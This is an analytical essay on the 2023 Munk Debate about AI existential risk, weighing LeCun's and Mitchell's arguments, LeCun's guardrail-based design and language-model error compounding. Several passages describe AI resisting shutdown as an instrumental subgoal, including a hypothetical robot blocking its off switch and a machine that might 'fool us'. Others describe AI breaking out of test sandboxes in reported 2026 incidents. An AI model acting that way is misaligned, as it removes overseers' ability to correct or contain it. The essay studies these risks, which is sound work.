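# The case against AI as an existential threat: Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell at the 2023 Munk Debate

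## The debate and the two different cases against the resolution

The 2023 Munk Debate on artificial intelligence took place on 22 June before a full house at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat," and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The Aurea Foundation, a Canadian charity, has run the Munk Debates since 2008, usually twice a year. The audience votes before and after each debate, and the side that gains votes wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it.

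Bengio and LeCun were old colleagues. They and Geoffrey Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that almost all current AI relies on. In 2023 Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, which owns Facebook, and a professor at New York University. Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had moved into AI research, was president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technology. Mitchell was a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, and had written a bestselling introduction to AI.

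The months before the debate were tense. In March OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest public language model (an AI system that learns to predict the next piece of text). Later that month the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for six months. Munk Debates' event listing, *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), credited Tegmark and Elon Musk with leading that effort. On 30 May hundreds of researchers and executives, including Bengio and Hinton, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun took the opposite view, arguing in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a conversation with the AI researcher Andrew Ng, that people were mistaking fluency for intelligence.

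Each speaker had six minutes to open and then a short rebuttal. According to Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), about forty minutes of discussion followed, and then closing statements. Von Wendt openly sided with Bengio and Tegmark ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, had interviewed all four speakers for The Hub, a Canadian news outlet, shortly before the debate.

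### What counts as an existential threat

Griffiths took his definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, calls a risk existential if it threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or the permanent, drastic loss of that life's potential for a good future. A catastrophe that people survive can therefore still count. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 scholarly review that keeps Bostrom's wording, includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Mitchell used a narrower definition in her interview, "something that's going to essentially kill off all of humanity." The difference matters because the pro side also had in mind a future in which people lose control long before anybody dies.

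Tegmark described three routes to catastrophe in his interview. A rogue AI could relentlessly pursue a goal that doesn't match ours and wipe us out as a by-product, the way people have driven species extinct by cutting down rainforest for money. A person who wants to kill as many people as possible could get hold of a superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in practically every field, and tell it to do so. Or AI could outcompete us, with companies run by AI chief executives and armies led by AI generals beating those without them, until people are neither in charge nor economically useful. Bengio explained in his interview how a machine might turn on people without malice. Whatever its goal, it does better by surviving, and it survives better by controlling its surroundings, which include us. Survival is therefore an instrumental subgoal, one that helps with many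 other goals. Bengio did not think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself, but he worried about what researchers would build once they had found the abilities it lacked.

### LeCun's objection and Mitchell's

LeCun did not deny that very capable machines are coming. He told Griffiths that making AI safe is "just another engineering problem", and that people find it hard to imagine the solution because nobody has yet invented the design for human-level AI. He compared asking for safe AI now to asking for a safe turbojet in 1930. He said builders would begin with systems much less intelligent than humans, keep them where someone can switch them off, and make them smarter step by step. If they could not make it safe, "we're just not going to build it." He already favoured a design he calls objective-driven AI, in which a system acts by searching for the plan that best meets objectives its builders have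 set.

LeCun said that Hinton had recently cut his estimate for human-level AI from 50 or 100 years to perhaps 20. LeCun disputed the idea that an intelligent system will want to dominate anyone, not the new estimate.

Mitchell did dispute the timeline. She told Griffiths that current systems have no desires or agency of their own, and that she saw no evidence that AI would soon be capable and autonomous enough to replace people in everything they do. On stage she acknowledged "the incredible advances in AI" but rejected "unfounded speculations of emerging superintelligent AI", as quoted in *Munk Debate on AI*, a forum post from October 2025. The only scenario she found plausible at all was malicious use, and she trusted the resilience of societies and institutions to keep it from causing extinction. She said she could not possibly answer questions about AI 500 years from now.

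These are different claims about different quantities. Write the risk as a product:

risk = p × q

Here p is the chance that somebody builds human-level or stronger AI within a given period, say thirty years, and q is the chance of an existential catastrophe if somebody does. Mitchell mainly argues that p is tiny, while LeCun mainly argues that q is.

Some invented numbers show how the two fit together. Suppose a worried listener starts with p at 50 percent and q at 20 percent. Suppose also that Mitchell, if she is right, brings p down to 0.1 percent, and that LeCun, if he is right, does the same to q. (Neither of them offered these figures.)

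| Who is right | p | q | p × q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Only Mitchell | 0.1% | 20% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Only LeCun | 50% | 0.1% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Both | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If only one of the arguments is sound, it still cuts the risk at least 200-fold. But the remaining risk is hundreds of times larger than if both were sound, and a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing everything is not obviously acceptable.

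A listener in the hall didn't know which row of the table was true. If the listener gave each argument even odds of being right, independently of the other, the average risk would be 2.5 percent, nearly all of it from the case in which both arguments fail. At 90 percent each, the average would still be about 1 in 940, mostly from the 1 percent chance that both are wrong. Bostrom makes the general point that when an analysis yields a tiny probability, the chance that the analysis has a crucial flaw may be far larger, and most of the real risk may come from that possibility.

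This is especially awkward for LeCun, who compared the risk from AI to the risk of an asteroid wiping us out. Von Wendt reports that Tegmark put the asteroid risk at 1 in 100 million, without saying over what period. If p is 50 percent, q must be 1 in 50 million to match that figure. It is hard to see what could justify such confidence in a machine that doesn't exist. LeCun told Griffiths that he had not built his proposed solution, "so we don't know if it works."

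Mitchell's argument is weak in a different way, because it depends on how long a period it covers. The chance that somebody builds such AI can only grow over time, so her claim is much easier to defend for ten years than for a hundred, and "foreseeable future" doesn't specify how many years she means. LeCun's argument doesn't need a date, but it undercuts hers. Anyone who accepts his claim that engineers will eventually build human-level AI can't rely much on a tiny p, at least over the long run. Von Wendt suspected that the mismatch helped the con side anyway, because LeCun looked like the moderate on stage next to Mitchell's flat dismissal.

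### A resolution without a threshold

The resolution didn't define how large a risk must be to count as a threat, and the speakers used incompatible standards. "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent," Tegmark said on stage, while LeCun called the risk "negligible", both as quoted in *Munk Debate on AI*. They could both be right, since a risk of 1 in 100 million is above zero but most people would neglect it.

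On Tegmark's reading, the pro side could hardly lose, since nobody can prove that the risk is exactly zero. That makes the resolution too easy to defend. There is some chance that a meteorite will land on a picnic, but nobody says that picnics pose a threat to life. Whether a chance is negligible also depends on the stakes, and one that is fine to ignore for a cancelled flight may be far too high for human extinction. The lack of a good estimate doesn't settle the matter in LeCun's favor either, because, as Bostrom points out, a risk can be hard to quantify without being small.

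Even careful listeners mixed up the quantities. Von Wendt's summary at first gave 10 to 50 percent as Bengio's estimate of existential risk, or p × q. Bengio corrected him in the comments. The figure was an estimate of p, the probability that superhuman AI arrives at all, and it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom had little or no exposure to AI safety.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who agreed with the pro side, wrote soon afterwards that the speakers kept talking past each other, partly by shifting from whether a threat exists to when it might arrive. The resolution specifies no date. If astronomers found a giant meteor on course to hit Earth in 2123, Byrnes wrote, nobody would object to calling it an "existential threat". He also blamed his own side, and thought Bengio had come close to conceding that the worry depends on superhuman AI arriving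 within 20 years. Bengio had been clearer in his interview with Griffiths, saying that the work had to start now whether such AI was three years away or thirty.

Byrnes's meteor analogy doesn't fully answer Mitchell, though, because astronomers can compute a meteor's orbit, and she objected that nobody can make a comparable calculation for superintelligence. Almost any line of research might lead to disaster over an unlimited future, so a debate about AI research needs a time horizon to have a clear subject. The debaters didn't agree on one.

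The debate also drifted into policy. Whether AI could end humanity is a separate question from whether governments should pause research. Byrnes, for example, rated the risk as very high but was weakly against a proposed ban on large training runs. Mitchell's charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is also about where attention should go, and it has force only if the extinction risk is small. *Munk Debate on AI* suggests that a resolution on slowing research, or on releasing the most advanced models openly, would have suited the speakers' actual disagreements better.

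Saying that we will solve the safety problem is different from saying that there is no threat. Byrnes compared it to fire. Fires seldom spread through a modern city, so an outsider might conclude that they are no great problem, but the fire chief, whose crews and building codes are the reason they don't spread, thinks about the danger constantly. Bengio made the same point to LeCun on stage, saying that LeCun had been proposing solutions to the safety problem, "which means that there is a problem that needs to be fixed." LeCun has a decent reply, which is that aircraft would also fall out of the sky without good engineering, and we don't describe aviation research as a menace to passengers. But confidence in aircraft rests on decades of testing, while confidence in human-level AI rests on a forecast about what engineers will manage to do.

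### The vote

Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the resolution and 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. The voting app failed at the second vote, so Griffiths tried a show of hands, and the organisers then collected ballots by email. An early report had 61 percent for the resolution and 39 percent against, but the final count was 64 percent to 36. Munk Debates' results page, *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), gives the con side the win with a swing of 3 points. Others, such as Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, reported a gain of 4 points, probably because of rounding. A fall from 67.4 to 63.6 percent, for example, would be 3.8 points, which rounds to 4.

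LeCun and Mitchell won, although nearly two thirds of the voters still disagreed with them. A news item from Munk Debates (2023) stated that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but the figures don't establish that, because three points is the net change. The net change would have been the same if 20 percent of the audience had gone from yes to no and 17 percent from no to yes.

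The result is also weak evidence of who argued better. Nobody outside the organisation knows how many people returned the email ballot. If 500 did and they were a random sample of the hall, chance alone could move the result by about 4 points either way. They probably weren't a random sample, since people who answer an email after a debate may well differ from people who don't. The error could also run in the other direction. Von Wendt counted the raised hands he could see behind the stage in the video and got almost a tie.

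The scoring itself also favoured the con side, which began with 67 percent of the hall to win over, compared with only 33 percent for the pro side. One commenter on von Wendt's post observed that people without strong views tend to drift towards fifty-fifty when they hear two equally impressive teams disagree, whatever anyone says. The ballot also had a single box for "against", so it could not distinguish listeners who trusted LeCun to make powerful AI safe from those who agreed with Mitchell that no such AI was coming.

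## LeCun's argument that AI built around objectives can be made safe

LeCun was defending machines that nobody had built. He thinks language models are unsafe and will be replaced by something better, and a year before the debate he published a sketch of what that might be. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent that predicts the results of its actions before taking them. Most of the paper is about making machines more capable, but LeCun's case for safety depends on the same design.

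### How the design chooses an action

The agent first estimates the current state of the world from its sensors and proposes a sequence of actions. Its world model then predicts the states those actions would lead to. A cost module scores each predicted state, with higher numbers for worse states, and adds up the scores. The agent repeatedly adjusts the sequence to lower the total until it settles on a plan. It carries out only the first action or two, then estimates the state of the world again and starts over. Control engineers have used this method, called model-predictive control, for decades. LeCun's addition is to have the machine learn its world model and part of its cost from experience.

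The builders fix one part of the cost, the intrinsic cost, and learning cannot change it. The other part, called the critic, is learned, and it estimates what the intrinsic cost will be further ahead than the agent can practically simulate.

LeCun later divided the cost in a simpler way. In a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, separates the task objective, which measures how far the agent is from its goal, from guardrail objectives, which he defines as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". LeCun (2023) had used the same definition at MIT a month after the debate. A guardrail penalises harmful plans whatever the task. It also applies to every state along the way, while the task cost applies to the state in which the plan ends. If a plan leads through predicted states s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, the rule is to choose the plan with the lowest

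total cost = task(sₙ) + guardrails(s₁) + guardrails(s₂) + … + guardrails(sₙ)

### A robot with a kitchen knife

LeCun's sample guardrails, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, include not swinging an arm around near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. Suppose a robot has to put a knife away in a drawer while somebody is standing at the counter. The task cost is one point for every second the job takes, and the guardrail adds 100 points if the moving blade comes within a metre of a person. (The numbers are invented.)

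| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing the arm straight across the counter | 2 | 100 | 102 |
| Go around the person | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Without the guardrail, the fast plan would win 2 to 9. With it, the robot goes around, though nobody programmed the detour. The same guardrail will work when the robot is chopping onions. LeCun argues in the 2022 paper that designing an objective is much simpler than designing a complete behaviour, and that the agent can adapt when conditions change.

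If the person is behind an open fridge door, the world model predicts an empty counter, the guardrail adds nothing, and the robot swings the knife. Guardrails score predicted states, so they are only as reliable as the predictions. LeCun allows for uncertainty and says the agent can plan for the average case or the worst case, but neither fully solves the problem. If the world model gives a 5 percent chance that somebody is there, the fast plan averages 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 7 points, which is still lower than the slow plan's 9. Planning for the worst case would send the robot around, unless the worst case for the slow plan also has somebody stepping in the way. Then both plans get the 100 points, and the robot again chooses the fast one because 102 is lower than 109.

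The design can also fail when every prediction is right. A third plan might take four seconds, keep the knife well away from everyone and knock a pan of hot oil onto the floor next to a toddler. The world model predicts the spill, but no guardrail covers hot oil, so the plan's total penalty is 4 points and the robot chooses it. The builders can add a guardrail for hot oil, and LeCun expects to need many such low-level rules. That may be enough for a kitchen, but a machine as clever as its builders will come up with plans they never thought of, and they can't write specific penalties for those in advance.

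The size of the penalty also matters. In the diagrams in *World Models*, LeCun (2026) shows guardrails as costs alongside the task cost. If the agent simply adds them up, a big enough saving on the task can outweigh the guardrails, although the paper's phrase "subject to safety guardrails" sounds like a hard limit. If going around the person took two minutes, that plan would score 120 points, against 102 for swinging the knife past them, and the robot would choose the lower score to save time. The builders could forbid such plans outright, but then the robot would freeze whenever every plan carried some risk.

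The 2022 paper leaves two more gaps. Planning is slow, so LeCun has the agent train a fast reflex to imitate its plans. The reflex acts without using the world model or the cost, so nothing checks its actions against the guardrails. And although learning can't change the terms of the intrinsic cost, a separate module called the configurator sets the weight of each term, and a guardrail with a weight of zero has no effect. LeCun could probably close both gaps by checking the reflex's actions and holding the weights of the safety terms constant.

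### Byrnes's technical objection

Giving the machine a general concern for people is one way to guard against harms that nobody listed. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that in August 2025 Hinton proposed building "maternal instincts" into AI. LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of what he had advocated for years. He wanted broad guardrails for empathy and subservience to humans in addition to the low-level rules, and according to The Decoder he compared them to the instincts that evolution hardwired into parents.

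Byrnes had explained in May 2023 that this is hard because nobody knows what to write in the cost module. LeCun's paper suggests drives it might contain, including hunger, pain, curiosity, enjoyment of human company and praise, and discomfort at human pain. Byrnes argued that the first three would make a machine harder to control, and that the social drives probably wouldn't work.

For a robot, hunger means a low battery. A robot that minimises hunger does better if it controls its own power supply than if it depends on people who might not recharge it. Pain and curiosity create similar incentives, since people might damage the robot or fail to give it anything new to explore. Deleting these drives wouldn't be enough, Byrnes wrote, because the machine may need curiosity to learn, and because an ordinary goal such as designing a better solar cell also gives it a reason to seek control. Treating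 the robot well wouldn't be enough either, since sociopaths also feel hunger and pain and don't become kind when others treat them kindly.

The paper covers the social drives in a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how somebody might build them. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on whether somebody nearby is happy, praising the robot or in pain. A neural network learns to predict the scores, and the builders then freeze it and install it in the cost module. If the robot strapped people into beds and kept them on a heroin drip until they were so delirious that they thanked it, the network might score the scene almost perfectly, because the robot would have human company, happiness and praise, and nobody would be in pain.

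Byrnes wasn't predicting that particular outcome, but he worried that two learned parts of the system would have to evaluate things unlike anything they had learned from. The frozen network has to score scenes that no human rater ever saw, and the critic has to estimate the cost of plans that nobody has tried. Learned systems often make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, and here the planner is searching for the lowest cost. If the network wrongly gives a terrible plan a very good score, the planner will rank it first. Even if such a mistake affects only one plan in a million, a search through a million plans can easily find it.

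Byrnes was criticising his own reconstruction, and he invited LeCun to supply a more specific one. One commenter pointed out that the cost module would take as input the world model's internal description of a scene rather than the raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might ease the first problem, but thought it could make the scoring harder, because people would have to label internal states they can't interpret. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to the architecture that might meet his objections (H-JEPA is LeCun's name for his layered world model). Byrnes thought a solution probably exists, since human brains have some mechanism that makes most people care about others.

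Byrnes has shown that the design's safety depends on a component that LeCun left mostly unspecified, though not that the design must be dangerous. Engineers know how to write narrow guardrails, such as keeping a blade a metre from people, but these don't cover everything a clever machine might plan. Nobody knows how to write the ones that are broad enough, such as empathy. LeCun needs the chance of catastrophe from human-level AI to be tiny, and a solution that only probably exists doesn't make it that small.

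Before the debate, LeCun admitted to Griffiths that his solution was untested. He has since left Meta and become executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which builds AI around world models. The diagrams in his 2026 lecture still include guardrails, and he lists the complete architecture under "long-term vision". The results he lists there include robots that plan with learned world models. In one of those projects, the planner minimises the distance between the predicted final state and the target state, which is the task half of the rule. He lists no test of the guardrail half. A small test shouldn't be hard to set up. Researchers could put the knife robot in thousands of unfamiliar simulated kitchens and count how often it hurts somebody.

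### Safety by stages

LeCun doesn't expect anyone to get the guardrails right on the first attempt. He compares the process to the decades of hard work that made turbojets reliable. On stage he described building a system about as smart as a mouse, making sure it behaves, and only then building a smarter one. He held the same view in February 2026, saying in Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026) that human-level AI is "not going to be an event".

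Tegmark replied that this kind of gradual refinement works for less powerful technologies, but not for superintelligence. Investigators can study a failed engine so that the next one is better, but nobody would be left to learn from a failure that killed everybody.

LeCun's proposal to build AI in stages is a partial answer, because a mouse-level machine can't kill everybody. But the stages help only if good behaviour at one stage predicts good behaviour at the next. A mouse-level system leaves its off switch alone because it doesn't know what the switch does, so its behaviour is very weak evidence of how a system would act if it understood what happens when somebody presses the switch.

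The analogy also suggests that safety work has to wait for the invention, but Byrnes found problems in LeCun's design on paper. He also worried that if researchers finished everything except the cost module, they would know how to build powerful machines that are indifferent to people before they knew how to build ones that care.

Events in 2026 partly test LeCun's process, although the models involved don't follow his design. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes how OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for about a week and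 a half after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI then resumed training without live internet access and with continual tests of the containment.

This is roughly what LeCun said would happen. Containment failed, and the developers found out and corrected the problem. But he had also told Griffiths that early systems would be kept in a sandbox, and in 2026 the sandboxes of two leading companies failed. The companies could fix them afterwards because the damage was limited. Tegmark's objection is about cases where the damage isn't limited.

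The Anthropic incidents also resemble the case of the robot and the fridge door. A guardrail against attacking real computers won't prevent an attack if the world model predicts that they are simulated.

### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

LeCun's best-known argument is that fear of an AI takeover is "a projection of human nature on machines", as Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. He told Griffiths that people seek dominance, as baboons and chimpanzees do, because they are a social species with hierarchies. Orangutans, he argues, are intelligent but have no desire to dominate anybody, and the smartest humans generally aren't the ones who want to lead. He concludes that engineers can build very intelligent machines without that desire.

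LeCun is right that intelligence and the wish to dominate are separate, and this is a good reply to anyone who expects machines to become power-hungry just by getting smarter. But it doesn't answer Bengio's argument that self-preservation is an instrumental subgoal of almost any goal. Harm also doesn't require a wish to dominate, since orangutans are losing their forests to people who have no such wish.

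This can happen under LeCun's own planning rule. Suppose somebody reaches for the robot's off switch before the knife is in the drawer. If the robot lets them press it, the job never gets done, and the task cost is, say, 50. If it blocks their hand, it finishes one second late at a cost of 10. Under the rule, the robot picks the lower-cost plan and blocks the hand, even though it has no drive for survival.

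A guardrail for subservience could add a 100-point penalty for blocking the hand, and then the robot would accept the shutdown. But the guardrail would also have to cover less obvious kinds of resistance, such as waiting until the person has left the room. Bengio told Griffiths that a machine might need "to please us, to fool us" to reach its goal. The robot's obedience depends on the guardrail, so Byrnes's question of how to write it still applies.

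A kitchen robot would probably never consider such plans, because it looks only a few seconds ahead. LeCun wants machines that look much further. In his standard example, an agent travelling from his office at New York University to Paris sets itself the subgoal of reaching the airport, which it breaks down into going down to the street and finding a taxi. Staying switched on is as useful for getting to Paris as finding the taxi. LeCun sensibly puts guardrails at every level of the plan, but somebody still has to write them.

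In 2026 LeCun also compared AI to human staff. Digital Watch quotes him saying that AI "is going to be our staff", and that professors and politicians already work with people smarter than themselves. But human staff have human drives, such as wanting to be liked, mostly caring about other people, and needing their salaries. LeCun can't easily reassure us both that machines will lack human drives and that they will serve us as human employees do.

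### Who would build a dangerous machine

LeCun told Griffiths that if AI systems turn out to be dangerous, "people will not want them", so nobody without bad intentions has a reason to build them. He pointed to the nuclear-powered cars and rockets that people seriously considered in the 1950s. Engineers gave them up because of the radiation and the risk of spreading nuclear material.

Bengio replied on stage that what is profitable for a company can differ from what is good for society. Fossil fuel companies hid the harm they were doing because the business was profitable, and he wanted governments to narrow that gap. Customers have a strong reason to refuse a product that might kill them, but a much weaker one when the danger falls mostly on other people or is a small chance of a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Nuclear technology is also an awkward example for LeCun, because governments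 didn't pursue nuclear-powered cars but did build tens of thousands of warheads, and most of them believed they were protecting their own people.

OpenAI's pause counts in LeCun's favour, since the company did stop when it saw a danger. But it stopped to fix its containment and carry on, so the pause didn't test his claim that people would abandon a machine they could not make safe.

### Whose AI is stronger

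LeCun told Griffiths that, compared with people who have bad intentions, the good people are "considerably more numerous and well-funded" and "will have more powerful AI". As evidence, he said social media companies already rely on AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech.

Moderation favours the defence, though, because the company owns the platform, can scan every post, and can tolerate missing some. Attacks on computer systems are a harder test. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and it thought good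 security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

LeCun was right that defences exist, and the strongest models do belong to large, well-funded companies, but the attacks still rose. An attacker needs only one organisation that has fallen behind on its security, while the defenders have to protect all of them, so having the better model doesn't guarantee a successful defence. None of these attacks came close to threatening human survival, but defenders would have to stop every attempt at one that could.

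Byrnes's more basic reply was that LeCun's argument assumes the good people have powerful AI that does what they want. If nobody has solved the problem of the cost module, they have no such AI, however numerous and well funded they are.

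## What language models lack and what people read into them

In the interview that The Hub published, LeCun told Griffiths that autoregressive models, such as the language models of 2023, are "intrinsically unsafe" and can't plan. These models produce text one piece at a time, with each piece depending on those before it. He bet that they would disappear "within five years", or by mid-2028, because people would replace them with something easier to control.

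LeCun's reassurance depends on that bet, so it weakens as language models improve. He said that if somebody did reach human-level intelligence just by making such models bigger, the result would be intrinsically unsafe. He wasn't worried, because he didn't believe this would happen and expected something like his objective-driven AI to take over first.

### Why LeCun expected them to fail

His mathematical argument comes from lectures he gave in 2023. On a slide at MIT that July, LeCun drew all possible answers to a question as a branching tree in which only some branches are correct. At each step the model adds a token, which is a word or part of one, and with probability e it leaves the correct branches. If it can never get back, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is

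P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has an independent 1 percent chance of error, the chance that the whole answer is correct is about 37 percent for 100 tokens and 0.004 percent for 1,000. LeCun concluded that these models "are doomed" and that nobody can fix them without a major redesign. LeCun (2024) used the same slide at the University of Washington, and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he was still making the argument in September 2025.

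The algebra is correct, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the argument assumes the error rate is the same at every step, the errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

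Correcting errors makes the biggest difference. If the model repairs 99 percent of its errors as it goes, the rate of lasting errors drops from 1 in 100 steps to 1 in 10,000, and a 1,000-step answer is right about 90 percent of the time. But this only delays the collapse, since the chance of a right answer falls to about 0.005 percent at 100,000 steps.

If the model can recover from every mistake, there is no collapse. Miranda suggests treating the model as switching between being on track and off track. At each step, it goes off track with probability e and gets back on with probability r. In the long run, the chance that it is on track approaches r / (r + e). If e is 1 percent and r is 50 percent, that chance is about 98 percent, however long the answer gets. Mathematicians work this way, making mistakes and fixing them before publishing. But LeCun's formula is still right for actions that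 nobody can take back, such as a bank transfer or a missile launch.

### What happened when researchers counted the errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a simple task that needs no planning. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. On each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

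Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best performer in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. LeCun's formula with a 1 percent error rate gives 86 percent. The error rate rose because mistakes led to more mistakes. The more wrong answers the researchers planted in the record of earlier turns, the worse the models did at turn 100. Bigger models had the same problem.

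This is worse for language models than LeCun's own argument, but the problem went away in "thinking" models, which learn through trial and reward to write out their working before they answer. The thinking versions of Qwen3 were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add up in one go while getting the total right at least 80 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't get past six without writing out its working. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. In LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result gives an e of about 1 in 10,000.

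Sinha and colleagues point out that the formula also gives grounds for optimism. A model that gets 99 percent of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9 percent, it has the same chance of finishing about 693 steps. That improvement would barely change an exam score, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) went much further with a weaker model in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. GPT-4.1 mini got roughly one move in a thousand wrong, so on its own it had essentially no chance of finishing without an error.

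The researchers made a separate call to the model for every move, showing it only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. They asked at least three times, and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. They also threw out replies that were too long or badly formatted, because those were more likely to be wrong. If the model is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer competing with the right one, a lead of k votes picks the right move with probability

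pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

For p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote is wrong about once in a billion moves, so the whole run has a 99.9 percent chance of success. The actual run had no errors.

The researchers supplied the strategy and cut the task into tiny pieces, and an ordinary computer program could solve the puzzle instantly. Few real jobs divide up so neatly. Still, the result contradicts LeCun's claim that a small error rate makes any long answer fail, and taking a vote is hardly a major redesign of the model.

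### Language models in late 2026

LeCun's 2023 slides listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things these models are not good for. The claim about mathematics is out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, and helped solve long-standing open problems. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how hard some logic problems are, as Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

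Software projects done with AI have become very long too. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how one engineer supervised Claude as it ported about 535,000 lines of code to Rust in 11 days. If 1 percent of the lines had contained a lasting error, the port would have had more than 5,000 errors.

Miranda's account of recovery fits mathematics and programming because a model can try again after receiving feedback on its mistakes. The refutation came with a proof that a computer could check, and a programmer can run code to see whether it works.

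The results are less impressive where no such check exists. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) described an earlier round, with tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leaders in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

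LeCun's complaint about planning holds up better here, though "can't plan" is still too strong. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. A system with no ability to plan would struggle to complete tasks that long.

### Are they still autoregressive?

The models that Sinha and Meyerson tested are autoregressive, meaning they write one token after another, so they are the kind LeCun said would disappear. The newest models are harder to classify because the leading companies don't publish full designs. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, calls GPT-6 Astra "lightly looped". A looped network runs data through some of its layers more than once, which changes how much computation goes into each token, but it can still write tokens one by one. There is no public sign that autoregressive models are disappearing,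 and the bet has about a year and a half left.

Looping would also matter for LeCun's objection, in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), that a language model spends the same amount of computation on every token, so a hard yes-or-no question gets no more computation than an easy one. Thinking models already avoid much of this problem by writing thousands of tokens before they answer.

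LeCun predicted that autoregressive models would disappear. He could defend this by narrowing it to pure large language models (LLMs), in which case he was largely right. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, and LeCun says these are "no longer pure LLMs". But they still contain an autoregressive model, so his original prediction doesn't hold for them. His own 2023 chatbot design also kept an autoregressive model to put the planned answer into words.

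By July 2025 LeCun was making a more modest claim. He told the Digital Watch audience that he had called language models a dead end only for reaching human-level AI, and that they were useful and would still have a role in turning thoughts into language. This is much easier to defend than his May 2023 prediction, reported in *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023), that nobody in their right mind would be using them in five years. He has also pushed back his timeline. In Digital Watch's *Debating Technology* (2025), he expects a new kind of AI within three to five years, which could mean as late as 2030.

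LeCun may yet be right that language models will never match people at everything. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he dismissed the industry's bet on them as "complete BS". But he also warned that it "might be dangerous" for companies to let these systems take actions whose results they can't predict. People are using these systems now, and they are far more capable than they were when he made his bet.

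### What isn't written down

Mitchell also thinks language models lack something, but she starts from how people learn. She told Griffiths that babies poke and grab at the world to find out how it works, and that much of what they learn never gets written down, so a model trained on text can't pick it up from Wikipedia.

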